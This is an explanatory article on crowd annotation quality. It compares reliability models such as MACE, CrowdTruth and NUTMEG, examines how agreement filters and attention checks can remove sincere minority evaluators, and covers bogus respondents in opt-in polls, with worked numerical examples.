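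### What happens to a consistent minority

All these methods assume that each item has one correct label, so if a minority of evaluators apply a different standard, the models can represent their disagreement only as error.

In a hypothetical set of 100 comments, the majority of evaluators considers 50 toxic and 50 harmless. A minority disagrees about 20 comments of each kind, and its members never answer carelessly. Because the model's "truth" follows the majority, a minority member calls 60% of the "toxic" comments toxic and 40% of the "harmless" ones. MACE would therefore estimate θ at about 0.2, as if this person answered carelessly on four items out of five. If the minority disagreed about 50 comments, θ would be 0. If it disagreed about 70, Dawid and Skene's method would count its votes in reverse, treating a sincere "toxic" as evidence that the comment is harmless.

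The table of answers contains a pattern that would prevent this mistake. Two members of the minority agree with each other on all 100 comments, while two people who flipped a coin on 80% of items would agree on only 52% (0.6² + 0.4²). The models don't use this pattern because they assume that evaluators err independently given the correct answer. Shared standards and shared misunderstandings both violate that assumption.

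In an early medical study, *Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments*, Wilson, Williams, Skene and colleagues (1980) asked ten anaesthetists whether patients were fit for an operation, using data from 200 patients. They analysed the answers in two ways. The first analysis used kappa and found clusters of anaesthetists who agreed well with each other. The second estimated a single "true" fitness category for each patient and placed each anaesthetist on a scale from optimism to pessimism. A pessimistic cluster could have a different tolerance for risk, which the second analysis would record as error.

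Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *CrowdTruth 2.0*, tried to take account of like-minded evaluators. They belong to the same research effort as Aroyo and Welty's criticism of the single correct label, and their score has two parts:

evaluator quality = agreement with the item's combined answers × average agreement with other evaluators

Both parts run from 0 to 1. Every evaluator and item starts with a quality of 1, and repeated rounds then recalculate each score using the others as weights. Evaluators with low scores count for less, and so do items on which people disagree, so an ambiguous item does less to lower the scores of the people who labelled it.

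Suppose eight majority members and two minority members label the same 100 comments, and the two groups disagree on 40. In the first round, a minority member agrees with other individuals 64% of the time on average and scores 0.65 for agreement with the combined answers. Multiplying the two gives 0.42. A majority member scores 0.90, and someone flipping a coin would score about 0.27 when measured against the same ten people. The next round raises the minority members to about 0.5 because the disputed comments count for less, but they still look like mediocre workers.

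Dumitrache and colleagues suggest that agreement between evaluators can reveal "communities of thought". But their score averages each evaluator's agreement with all the others, so members of a small community score low even if they agree perfectly with one another. Finding such a community would require looking at the agreement between individual pairs of evaluators.

### One truth for each group

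Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, kept MACE's account of careless answering but dropped the single truth. Their model needs to know which subpopulation each evaluator belongs to, such as an age group or a gender. It then supposes that the answers arose in this way:

1. Each item has a true label for each subpopulation. Before seeing any answers, the model considers all labels equally likely.
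2. For each item, evaluator j tries with probability θⱼ.
3. An evaluator who tries gives the true label of their own subpopulation.
4. An evaluator who doesn't try draws an answer from a personal careless pattern.

The model estimates the group labels, every θ and every careless pattern together from the actual answers. In the example with 40 disputed comments, minority members would now get a θ near 1, because their answers consistently match their own group's.

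Ivey and colleagues tested the model on simulated data, where they knew the right answers. They created 150 evaluators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority group, and 500 items with two possible labels. Each item received five answers, so each evaluator labelled about 17 items. They varied the share of items on which the groups disagreed, from 0 to 100%, and the average rate of careless answers, which were chosen at random, from 0 to 25%.

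In simulations, NUTMEG, majority voting, Dawid and Skene's method, MACE and two other reliability models all recovered the majority's labels well. As the majority and minority groups disagreed more, the older methods became steadily worse at recovering the minority's labels, while NUTMEG still recovered most of them. NUTMEG's estimates of how careful each person was had an average correlation of 0.81 with the truth, against 0.58 for MACE. That average includes simulations in which the groups disagreed about everything, so NUTMEG's advantage is probably smaller where they mostly agree.

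NUTMEG was less accurate for the minority than for the majority, and its accuracy for the minority fell by an average of 4.22% as careless answering rose from 0 to 25%. The main problem is a shortage of answers from the minority. With five answers per item, about a third of the items have none from a minority that makes up 20% of evaluators. NUTMEG fills such a gap by finding other items with the same estimated majority label and averaging its estimates of the minority's labels for them. This works well if the groups nearly always agree or nearly always disagree, but it is little better than chance if they disagree on half of the items.

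In a second simulation, with 10% careless answering and disagreement on a fifth of the items, five answers per item gave 92% accuracy for a group that made up 30% of evaluators. Matching that accuracy for a group of 10% would take more than 15 answers per item. Much of this difference arises because some items get no answers from the group. This happens on about one item in six for the larger group with five answers per item, and on about one in five for the smaller group with 15. Ivey and colleagues recommend recruiting enough people from each group rather than collecting more answers from everyone.

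The model reported some disagreement even when the groups agreed on everything. This can happen when an item has only one minority evaluator and that person answers carelessly, because the model can treat that answer as the view of the whole group. When the groups disagreed on everything, the model reported too little disagreement.

These simulations show how well the model works when its assumptions hold, because the researchers generated the data with one true answer per item for each group and gave the model each evaluator's group. For a harder test on real data, Ivey and colleagues used POPQUORN, a collection of politeness and offensiveness ratings that records each evaluator's gender, age, race and education. They cleaned the ratings with NUTMEG, trained classifiers to predict each group's answers, and compared the predictions with the answers of new evaluators.

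For politeness, NUTMEG's labels produced better predictions than majority voting, MACE or the raw answers. For offensiveness, no method was significantly better than any other. People disagreed a great deal about offensiveness, for instance over whether an encouraging remark with a swear word was offensive, but Ivey and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that demographic groups did not differ systematically. The test is limited because the new evaluators' answers were unfiltered, so a classifier could gain by predicting their careless answers as well as their opinions.

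### Reliability in pairwise votes

The models so far deal with labels rather than choices between two responses. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, add a reliability number β (beta) for each evaluator to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(evaluator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (score of A − score of B)))

An evaluator with β = 1 follows the shared scores, one with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with β = −1 prefers whatever the scores rank lower. Like Dawid and Skene's method, this method alternates between estimating β from the current scores and estimating the scores from the current β. In their experiments, Shejole and colleagues found it more robust than earlier methods when many evaluators were spammers.

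The model still uses one set of scores for every evaluator, so someone with the opposite taste looks like an adversary. Suppose 70% of people prefer long replies, 30% prefer short ones, and everyone chooses their preferred kind 80% of the time. Long replies then win 62% of votes (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). If the model gives the first group a β of 1 and the second a β of −1, it reverses the second group's votes and estimates that a reliable evaluator would choose the long reply 80% of the time. A developer who used those scores would train a chatbot to please the 70% and believe the data were cleaner than before. The formula also gives the same probabilities if every β and every score changes sign, so you can't tell from the votes alone which group is the adversary.

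Two earlier models that Shejole and colleagues review describe particular habits more directly. In FactorBT (2019), an evaluator's choice can depend partly on irrelevant features such as position on the screen, so the model can describe someone who always presses the left-hand button. BARP (2024) includes a term for each evaluator's bias for or against a category of items. If the category were one company's models, this term could capture employees who vote for their employer's models, but someone who sincerely prefers those models would get the same bias.

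In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) use error tables to rank AI systems. They give each response credit in proportion to the estimated probability that it is correct, instead of deciding whether it is. They then leave out random evaluators and check whether the ranking changes. On MT-Bench, a set of 65 people's judgements of six models, their ranking changed less than rankings from majority voting or from Dawid and Skene's method. The choice of method made little difference where evaluators mostly agreed.

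A stable ranking can still be a poor summary of opinion, because if a method gives dissenters almost no weight, leaving some of them out won't change the result. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that their model could obscure genuine minority views, and that shared biases or social influence would violate its assumption that evaluators err independently.

### Looking for groups in the answers

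NUTMEG needs someone to supply the groups. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) infer them from the evaluators' answers. They calculate kappa for each pair of evaluators, treat lower agreement as greater distance, and use a standard clustering method to group people who agree. They combine the answers within each group and train a model on the results. For example, the 11 evaluators who labelled a set of Nigerian Pidgin texts for sentiment formed groups of three, three and five.

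The study covers 40 datasets in 18 languages, but clustering applies to only 15 of the datasets. In the others, the same few people labelled every item, so each person counted as a cluster. Results on the 15 were mixed. On the Nigerian Pidgin texts, one model per cluster, combined by vote, scored 51.4 out of 100, against 24.0 for one model per person and 23.5 for a model trained on majority labels. On hate speech in Igbo, the majority-label model scored 83.7 and the cluster models scored 80.4.

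These scores barely test whether the clusters represent real perspectives, because Belay and colleagues measured success by agreement with the majority label. A method that preserved a minority's view perfectly would not score any higher for it. They also set the number of clusters by the smallest number of answers any item had, usually three, so the method could not find that there were two camps or none. And the method assigns everyone to a cluster, including people who answer at random and agree with nobody.

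Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, test whether known groups explain why ratings polarise. They measure polarisation by finding the most common rating and then looking for a second peak. Suppose the shares of people giving a comment each rating from 1 to 5 are 40%, 15%, 5%, 10% and 30%. The largest rise from one rating to the next is 20 points, between 4 and 5. Dividing that by the main peak's 40% gives a polarisation of 0.5. If all the low ratings came from women and all the high ones from men, each group on its own would have a polarisation of 0, and gender would explain the split.

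In any large crowd, some people will give an item the same rating, and a group made up of them has no polarisation, whoever they are. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos therefore compare real groups with random groups of the same size. They compare them separately for each comment and average the results, because pooling comments can hide a real difference. If women find only the first of two comments toxic and men find only the second toxic, each group's pooled ratings will have two peaks.

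They also report "inherent" polarisation, which no division of the evaluators could explain. It appeared in two datasets with about five or six answers per comment but never in two others with at least 69. The difference probably reflects the number of answers more than the evaluators. With 70 answers and a handful of options, at least three people are bound to give the same answer, which sets the measure to 0. The researchers suggest that a relevant group may be missing when few people rate a comment, and estimate that 20 evaluators per comment are enough for a reasonably reliable result.

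Race was related to polarisation in three of the four datasets, and men and women differed significantly from random groups in two. In the datasets with many evaluators per item, the effects were small, at most 0.13 on a scale from −1 to 1. The paper's formula and its explanation give opposite meanings to a positive value, so the results are better evidence that a group differs from random ones than of how it differs. Careless answering could also produce an effect. If it is more common in one group, that group's ratings will be more scattered than a random group's, even if everyone holds the same views.

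### Who counts as a group

The amount of disagreement a model attributes to carelessness depends on how many groups it allows. With a single group, NUTMEG has the same structure as MACE, and a consistent minority looks careless. With a separate group for every evaluator, each person's answers define their own truth, so everyone can have a θ of 1 and nobody looks careless. Between these extremes, the researcher's choice of groups determines which dissenters the model treats as genuinely disagreeing rather than careless.

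Demographic groups are convenient, but the offensiveness results suggest that they can miss important divisions among evaluators. Many datasets don't record demographics, and collecting them means storing personal information. Ivey and colleagues suggest that groups inferred from behaviour could replace demographic ones, though they have not tested this. Inferring groups risks circularity, since people who are grouped because they agree will naturally agree with their group.

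People also differ within groups, but NUTMEG makes what Ivey and colleagues call a simplifying assumption, that each group holds a single view. If a quarter of the women in a dataset view swearing differently from the rest, NUTMEG will treat them as MACE treats a minority in the whole population. Splitting the group further would help only if someone knew where to split it, and each smaller group would need more answers per item.

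Coordinated voting is even harder for these models to handle. Suppose 30 employees agree to vote for their company's model on a leaderboard. Their votes depend on which model wrote the response, so they are neither random nor uninformative. A clustering method could easily mistake the employees for a community with a distinct taste. If NUTMEG were given that cluster as a subpopulation, it would estimate a separate set of correct answers for it and rate its members as highly competent.

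Estimating a separate truth for each small group also makes those truths easier to manipulate. In Ivey and colleagues' simulated population, the minority has 30 members. If evaluators report their own group membership and everyone labels the same number of items, about 31 planted evaluators could outnumber the honest members and define the group's "true" labels, making the honest members look careless. In a model with a single truth, it would take 151 to outnumber all 150 evaluators. No adjustment to the model removes this problem, because a coordinated bloc and a sincere community can give identical answers. Telling them apart requires information beyond the answers, such as who the evaluators are, when they voted and what they stood to gain.

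## What filtering by agreement removes

Reliability models can keep everyone's answers and give some less weight. Many teams use the simpler method of removing the people who disagree most with the rest. This improves the data if careless people disagree more than careful ones do, but it can also remove careful people with unusual views.

Filtering is most common on tasks where people can reasonably differ. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract labelling methods from 1,603 papers on language technology. Among papers that used crowdworkers, 72% of those on social and subjective topics, such as hate speech and humour, described filtering or checking answers after collecting them, compared with 62.5% of the rest. These figures include attention checks and test questions as well as filtering by agreement.

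### A cut-off in practice

For *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, to label Reddit posts as pro-Brexit, anti-Brexit or neither. Eight workers labelled each post. Agreement in the first two large batches was lower than the team expected from its trials, and the team then found that a few prolific workers had answered at random or followed a fixed pattern. These workers had met the site's entry requirements of 1,000 completed tasks and a 98% approval rate. Rizoiu and colleagues think many clients approve bad work for fear of bad reviews.

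They therefore calculated how often each worker matched the majority of the other seven, and removed anyone who matched it less than 25% of the time. They reasoned that people who don't read the posts give near-random labels and so rarely match. For later batches they admitted only workers who had matched the majority at least half the time over 20 or more labels.

The 25% cut-off is too low to catch most random answering. Someone who picks among three labels at random will match the majority a third of the time, whichever label the majority chose. The 50% rule does exclude most random clickers. But a worker who always chose "neither" would pass both tests, because 77.9% of posts in the final dataset had that label. The 25% rule mainly catches people who keep giving a rare label. Always answering "anti-Brexit", for example, would match on about 18% of posts.

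After the removals, agreement rose from 75% to 87% in one batch and from 71% to 91% in the other. These figures exclude posts on which fewer than five of the eight workers agreed, which Rizoiu and colleagues discard as ambiguous. After the removals, that rule discarded 34% of the posts in the first batch and 68% in the second. Over all posts, agreement rose from 67% to 76% and from 60% to 72%. Even this rise is weak evidence that the removed workers were careless, because removing people who disagree with the majority raises agreement whatever their reasons. The team's inspection of the answers is better evidence. A majority rule also suits their task better than many others, because the stance of a post is closer to a matter of fact than the offensiveness of a joke.

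### Testing the filters

To test a filter, researchers need a dataset in which someone has identified the careless evaluators by other means and kept their answers. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (*Balancing Quality and Variation*, 2025) considered 22 datasets and could use only two. Some of the others had no record of careless evaluators, some no longer included the rejected answers, and in some only one person had been removed.

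One of the two is DICES-350, which Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe in *DICES Dataset*. 123 people in the United States judged the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which a person tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The team flagged 19 evaluators by hand, for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

The other is a survey of 207 crowdworkers about pay, privacy and working conditions, from Huang, Fleisig and Klein's *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023). They looked for careless respondents by reading the written answers, which they found more revealing than ratings. Fleisig and colleagues counted 40 of the 207 as careless and used 16 questions that everyone answered on a seven-point scale.

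Fleisig and colleagues ranked the evaluators in four ways: by MACE's estimate of how often each person tries, by CrowdTruth's quality score, by average kappa with everyone else, and at random. They then removed more and more people from the bottom of each ranking. At each stage they measured how accurately the filter separated careless people from careful ones, how widely the remaining answers were spread, and how far the average answer to each item had moved from the average among unflagged evaluators.

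| | DICES-350 | Crowdworker survey |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as careless | 19 of 123 | 40 of 207 |
| Accuracy if nobody is removed | 84.6% | 80.7% |
| Accuracy as removals increase | MACE and kappa help slightly, most at 2–4% removed; CrowdTruth soon does harm | No method ever beats removing nobody |
| Spread of answers | CrowdTruth narrows it most | All three methods narrow it |
| Distance from the unflagged average | Grows fastest with CrowdTruth | Changes little below 5% removed, then grows |

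Fleisig and colleagues conclude that teams should remove fewer than 5% of evaluators this way. Beyond that, every method moved the average answer further from the unflagged evaluators' average. When they compared full distributions of answers instead of averages, the pattern was less regular, with large fluctuations on DICES.

### Why removing people rarely helps

The accuracy figures start high because most evaluators are careful. Removing nobody from DICES in effect classifies everyone as careful, which is correct for 104 of 123 people, or 84.6%. Removing 19 people at random would catch about 3 of the 19 flagged evaluators (19 × 19/123) and lose about 16 careful ones. This would classify about 91 people correctly (3 careless people removed and 88 careful people kept), an accuracy of 74%.

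Each removal either corrects one mistake or adds one, so it improves accuracy only if the evaluator is more likely to be careless than not. An evaluator picked at random from DICES has a 15% chance of being careless, or odds of 19 to 104. A low score makes those odds even only if it is about 5.5 times as common among careless evaluators as among careful ones. The lowest few scores may be that informative, but even if the five lowest-ranked evaluators in DICES were all careless, removing them would raise accuracy only from 84.6% to 88.6%.

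This calculation treats removing a dissenter and keeping a careless person as equally serious mistakes. A team that wants to measure the range of opinion may lose more from the first, and so should want better than even odds that a person is careless before removing them. Suppose 70 of 100 careful people call a conversation safe and 30 call it unsafe. Adding ten people who always answer "safe" raises the share of "safe" answers from 70% to 73%, and adding ten who flip a coin lowers it to about 68%. Removing ten of the sincere dissenters instead raises it to 78%.

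### Fixed answers and random answers

The filters might still work well if careless people gave distinctive answers. Fleisig and colleagues checked this with entropy, which measures how evenly a person spreads their answers over the options. With three options, entropy is 0 for someone who always gives the same answer and 1.58 bits for someone who uses all three equally. Just over 60% of the unflagged answers in DICES were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure". A person whose answers followed those shares would have an entropy of about 1.2 bits. Someone who answers at random should therefore have unusually high entropy, and someone who always gives the same answer should have unusually low entropy.

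Most flagged evaluators had entropy and reliability scores in the same range as everyone else's. Those who stood out had very low entropy, meaning their answers varied less than those of careful people. MACE gave many of them low scores, but CrowdTruth missed some.

Fleisig and colleagues then tested the filters on artificial careless evaluators. Some answered at random, and others always gave the most common answer in the dataset. All three methods detected the random evaluators well, and were most accurate when they removed as many people as there were artificial evaluators. The evaluators who always gave the same answer were much harder to detect. MACE found all of them in DICES, but CrowdTruth and kappa did badly there, and all three methods failed on the survey.

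An invented example shows how an evaluator who always gives the same answer can pass an agreement filter. Suppose evaluators rate 100 conversations as safe or unsafe. For 60 of the conversations, 80% of careful evaluators say "safe", and for the other 40, 35% do. A strict evaluator reads every conversation and rates half of the first group and all of the second unsafe.

| Evaluator | Average agreement with a careful person | Kappa |
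|---|---|---|
| A typical careful person | 63% | 0.21 |
| Someone who always answers "safe" | 62% | 0 |
| The strict evaluator | 56% | 0.20 |
| Someone who flips a coin | 50% | 0 |

A filter based on plain agreement would remove the strict evaluator long before the person who always answers "safe". Using kappa should avoid this mistake, because it corrects for chance agreement.

It is therefore surprising that kappa did no better than CrowdTruth on the artificial fixed answers. Fleisig and colleagues attribute this to the high agreement that such answers receive. Another possible explanation is how the software handled pairs of people who both always answered "safe", for whom kappa is undefined because the formula becomes 0/0. On the real flagged evaluators in DICES, kappa did about as well as MACE.

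MACE failed on the survey for a different reason. The same answer was the most common one for most questions, so it usually became MACE's estimate of the truth. As a result, the artificial evaluators who always gave that answer appeared never to make a mistake, while careful people with other opinions looked less competent.

### How far the results reach

The finding about fixed answers rests mainly on DICES, where it is partly circular. Giving every conversation the same label was one reason for flagging evaluators, so some of those flagged were bound to have low entropy. The survey avoids this problem because its flags came from written answers, but the pattern was less clear there.

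DICES may also make random answering look fixed. Its evaluators answered 16 safety questions about each conversation, and Aroyo and colleagues recorded an evaluator's overall label as "unsafe" if any answer was "yes". Someone choosing at random among "yes", "no" and "unsure" would avoid "yes" on all 16 questions only about 0.15% of the time, since (2/3)¹⁶ ≈ 0.0015. Nearly all of that person's overall labels would be "unsafe", so the entropy of those labels would be close to 0. Fleisig and colleagues used these overall labels, so some of the fixed answering they found could have been random clicking.

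The flags may be wrong, since a person who works fast may simply read fast. Aroyo and colleagues say that separating sincere disagreement from noise needs more work. According to their published counts, the flags led to the removal of 14 of 61 men but only 5 of 62 women, which reduced the share of men from 50% to 45%. The men may really have been less careful, but removing them also gave less weight to any view more common among men. Careful checking by hand can therefore change whose opinions a dataset represents.

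Both datasets come from the United States and concern questions without a single right answer. Filters may do better on factual tasks, where MACE's estimates closely tracked accuracy in the tests by Hovy and colleagues. Fleisig and colleagues tested only filters that use the answers themselves, and they suggest adding other evidence, such as the time spent on each item, a worker's past approval rate and questions with known answers.

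### Agreement as a goal

Munir and colleagues argue in their review that treating a high agreement coefficient as proof of quality encourages teams to filter too much, because it rewards them for removing divergent evaluators or labels. They trace this to what they call the "noisy sensor" fallacy, the assumption that evaluators are instruments that all measure the same truth with some error. In their reading, papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tend to treat disagreement as something to remove, while proposals for preserving it come mainly from sociology and the humanities. They also cite research in which 42% of experiments excluded minorities by dropping small categories during data preparation.

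Fleisig and colleagues' filters did remove careful dissenters, which supports part of this criticism. But Munir and colleagues go too far when they say that high agreement requires eliminating people or labels, because evaluators agree readily when the items are clear. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026), crowdworkers labelled German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants. Pairs of workers agreed on more than 90% of comments on the clearest topics but on only 56% to 69% on the most contested ones. A careful worker who happens to receive mostly contested comments will therefore score lower on agreement than an equally careful colleague, and could be removed by a fixed cut-off.

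Agreement with the majority is also a doubtful measure of how carefully an evaluator answered. In DICES, safety experts disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations. In most of these, the expert called the conversation unsafe and the crowd called it safe. An evaluator who applied the experts' standard would have matched the majority only about two-thirds of the time, so a strict enough cut-off would have removed them.

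### Narrower rules

A team can instead look directly for people who give the same answer whatever the item. *PhyGround* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI video models handle physics, removed people mainly for giving the same or nearly the same score to everything. A separate rule covered people who gave one score to every question about a video but changed it for the next video, because their scores vary overall and would pass the first test. Strong disagreement with other evaluators was grounds for removal only alongside other evidence, such as unplayed videos. These rules are safer for dissenters than an agreement cut-off, but they work only if the items differ enough that no careful person would score them all alike.

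Teams can also report how much their conclusions depend on whom they excluded. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated its main analyses without people who had given the same answer to all 20 texts. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a separate team decided whom to exclude, on grounds unrelated to the two measures being compared, and removed one evaluator. Restoring that person's 14 reviews changed the main result only from 72.4% to 72.3%. Other researchers can repeat such a check only if the team also publishes the rejected answers.

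## Attention checks and written reasons

Agreement filters measure effort by the answers themselves, so they can wrongly flag an unusual opinion as careless. A team can avoid this by looking for signs of effort that don't depend on the opinion. It can insert questions with known answers, record how long people take, and ask them to explain their choices.

### Questions with known answers

An attention check is a question inserted only to see whether the evaluator is reading. The simplest kind tells evaluators which option to choose. Another kind is a statement nobody should agree with, such as "All my friends are aliens". A gold question has a known right answer but looks like an ordinary item, so it is harder to spot. It tests how well the evaluator does the task as well as whether they are paying attention.

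Many teams combine several kinds of attention check. In an example from *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), each batch of 40 questions about tweets contained one instruction to give a particular answer, two repeated questions, and two tweets that the researchers considered clearly unoffensive or highly offensive. They dropped every batch with two or more wrong answers on these five checks, which removed 12% of the data.

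The correct answers to attention checks need to vary. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), people rated AI-generated images for harm, and all five checks used harmless images, such as a picture of an Irish dog. Someone who marked everything "not at all harmful" would pass all five, so the researchers separately flagged anyone who chose "not harmful" more than 35 times in about 55 items. *More than just noise* (Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan, 2026) identified careless students with a single item that told them to choose "Neutral". It flagged 126 of 1,112 students, but anyone who chose "Neutral" for every item would have passed.

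Passing the attention checks doesn't guarantee useful answers. One candidate for the German hate-speech study by Hakimi and colleagues passed them but barely agreed with the other evaluators on one of the two questions, with an average kappa of 0.13. That person may have misunderstood the question or held a different view of it, and the checks can't show which. An employee who votes for their own company's model can also pass the checks by reading carefully.

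### How many failures to allow

Suppose each check has two possible answers, so a careless person passes half the time by guessing, and a careful person passes 95% of the time. A single check misses half of the careless people. Repeating the check catches more of them, but the number of careful people it wrongly rejects depends on how many failures the team allows.

| Who is excluded | Careless people caught | Careful people excluded |
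|---|---|---|
| Anyone who fails a single check | 50% | 5% |
| Anyone who fails at least 1 of 5 | 97% | 23% |
| Anyone who fails at least 2 of 5 | 81% | 2% |
| Anyone who fails at least 2 of 10 | 99% | 9% |
| Anyone who fails at least 3 of 10 | 95% | 1% |

In a group of 15 careless and 85 careful people, excluding anyone who fails even one of five checks would remove nearly all the careless people and about 19 careful ones. Excluding only those who fail two or more would remove 12 careless people and 2 careful ones.

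Attention checks work better when they are harder to pass by guessing. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) put three checks in every 30 posts and discarded the work of anyone who failed two. This rule would catch half of the people who click at random if there were two possible labels, and 84% if there were four.

The choice of threshold can greatly change how many people are excluded. In *The effectiveness of warning statements in reducing careless responding*, one group of 289 crowdworkers answered six checks, and 45% missed at least one, 26% at least two and 9% at least three. A percentage threshold can also be stricter than it looks when there are few checks. Hakimi and colleagues required 80% accuracy and excluded a candidate who got two out of three right. A careful person who passes 95% of checks would fail a three-check test with that threshold 14% of the time.

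### Careful people who fail

These calculations assume that all careful people are equally likely to pass. Suppose someone reading slowly in a second language tries hard but passes only 80% of the checks. The rule of two failures in five would exclude 26% of such people, compared with 2% of other careful people. The rule of three in ten would exclude 32%. More checks give a better estimate of how often a person fails, but they don't show whether the cause is low effort or poor comprehension. For this reason, the *Data Quality Assurance Plan* from Faunalytics, a research nonprofit, advises against relying on comprehension checks alone.

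Some people understand a check but refuse to comply. Silber, Roßmann and Gummer (2022), in *The Issue of Noncompliance in Attention Check Questions*, estimated that 61% of those who failed a check in a web survey did so deliberately. Some respondents found such checks controlling or annoying. More people passed when the researchers gave an understandable reason for the check, and adding one takes little effort.

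Others interpret the question in a way its designer did not expect. In *I'm paid biweekly, just not by leprechauns*, Curran and Hauser (2019) had people talk through their answers to absurd statements. Some gave valid reasons for a supposedly wrong answer, much more often for some statements than for others. As the title suggests, someone who is paid every two weeks might agree that they are "paid biweekly by leprechauns" because part of it is true. *Using Effective Attention Checks in Surveys*, by the polling company Morning Consult, reports failure rates from under 1% to well over 50% for several kinds of check in one survey. The same respondents took them all, so much of that range must come from differences between the checks.

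Failing a check is still evidence of carelessness. In *Using Instructed Response Items as Attention Checks in Web Surveys*, Gummer, Roßmann and Silber (2021) found that people who failed were also more likely to rush, skip questions, repeat the same answer and contradict themselves.

### When the right answer is an opinion

On subjective tasks, gold questions can lead a team to exclude people for disagreeing with the questions' designer. Suppose a team had picked five DICES conversations at random as gold questions, used the safety experts' labels as the right answers and allowed one mistake. The experts disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations, so the team would have had a 55% chance of excluding someone who always answered like the majority.

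Teams can reduce this problem by using only extreme cases. In the *CrowdWorkSheets* example, researchers chose tweets on which they expected no disagreement. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes a method for choosing preference questions whose answers are highly certain. But a person who skims can often get the easiest items right, so these questions mainly catch people who aren't looking at all. The answers may also seem certain because earlier evaluators shared an outlook.

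A range of acceptable answers is more tolerant than a single correct answer. *Play Favorites* (2025) had three experts rate each response in a gold set and accepted any rating from the experts' lowest to their highest. Someone choosing at random would pass 60% of the time if the experts gave 2, 3 and 4 out of 5, but only 20% of the time if all three gave 4. However, that narrow range would also reject a careful evaluator who disagreed with all three experts.

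### Speed, runs and contradictions

Teams can also look for carelessness in how people answer, without adding any checks. Very fast answers suggest that someone isn't reading, but researchers have struggled to find a cutoff that separates attentive people from inattentive ones (Rettig and Blom, 2024). A common rule for surveys is two seconds per question. Reading two 200-word chatbot replies takes about a minute and a half at 250 words a minute, so that rule would catch almost nobody in a comparison task. A much higher cutoff would exclude fast readers and people who can see early on that one reply is wrong. Total time is also easy to inflate by leaving the page open. The reviewers for *Whose View of Safety?* therefore looked for people who spent less than 10 to 15 seconds on most items, with occasional long pauses.

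Long runs of one answer indicate fixed answering, unless the items deserve the same answer. Contradictory questions help distinguish the two cases. Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, gave 1,200 people on three crowdsourcing sites 27 pairs of opposed statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". On Prolific and Connect, people who agreed with one statement usually disagreed with its opposite. On Mechanical Turk, over 96% of the pairs had a positive correlation, so people who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the other. Fixed answering can produce positive correlations, because someone who always agrees will agree with both statements, whereas random answering would only have pulled the correlations towards zero.

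Kay then tried three common filters: an average of under two seconds per question, the same answer to more than half the questions in a row, and two or more failures on four attention checks. The positive correlations remained, including among workers with more than 500 completed tasks and approval rates above 95%. Some careless people switch between "agree" and "strongly agree", which breaks up the runs of identical answers that the second filter detects.

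Pairs of contradictory statements worked better as a test of individuals. Nearly half of the Mechanical Turk workers gave positively correlated answers across the 27 pairs, compared with 1% of people on Connect and none on Prolific. But a designer can misjudge what counts as a contradiction. Kay had to drop a pair about seldom feeling blue and being generally happy because the two statements turned out to mean the same thing. Answers to "I have many pets" and "I have few pets" were only weakly opposed even on Connect, perhaps because someone with no pets can reject both.

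Estimates of how many people answer carelessly depend heavily on the rules used to identify them. Ertuna and colleagues cite a range of 3% to 46%, with 8% to 12% typical. For Mechanical Turk, Kay cites estimates as high as 97.4%. Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The burden for high quality online data collection lies with researchers*, break down the 529 exclusions in the study behind the 97.4% figure. Of those respondents, 389 were ineligible, failed a quiz on the consent form or didn't finish. Only 63 were excluded for failing attention checks or for their response times.

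### People who say yes to everything

Careless answers distort results most when few people would truthfully give the answer being measured. Online opt-in polls recruit through adverts, email lists and sign-up pages, and pay a small reward for each completed survey. This attracts people whom pollsters call bogus respondents, who complete as many surveys as they can without trying to answer truthfully. Polls that choose people at random from a list of addresses largely avoid them, because people can't sign themselves up.

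*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026), written for the US polling organisation Pew Research Center, analyses an opt-in survey of 11,114 adults. Of these, 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social network that Pew had invented, and 9% said they had received payments in 2023 from a government agency that closed in 1920. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 8% said they had served on a rare type of icebreaker. In all, 18% answered yes to at least one of the four questions. Respondents can benefit from saying yes because many surveys begin by screening out people who don't report using a certain product or belonging to a certain group.

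Suppose 3% of a poll's respondents say yes to everything, and 1% of the others hold some rare view. If b is the share of yes-sayers and p the true share among everyone else, then:

recorded share = b + (1 − b) × p

If 3% of respondents say yes to every question and 1% of the honest respondents hold a view, the recorded share is 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.01, or about 4%, which is four times the true figure. Among 1,000 respondents, the 30 yes-sayers outnumber the 10 or so people who hold the view. If half of the honest respondents held it, the recorded share would be 51.5%, and hardly anyone would notice the error.

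The distortion is larger in groups that yes-sayers claim to belong to. Suppose 97 of the 970 honest respondents are Hispanic, and all 30 yes-sayers also answer yes when asked if they are. The poll then records 127 Hispanic respondents, 31 of whom (24%) appear to hold the rare view, compared with 1% of everyone else. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* describes a 2022 opt-in survey in which 24% of people who said they were Hispanic also said they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, compared with 2% of the rest.

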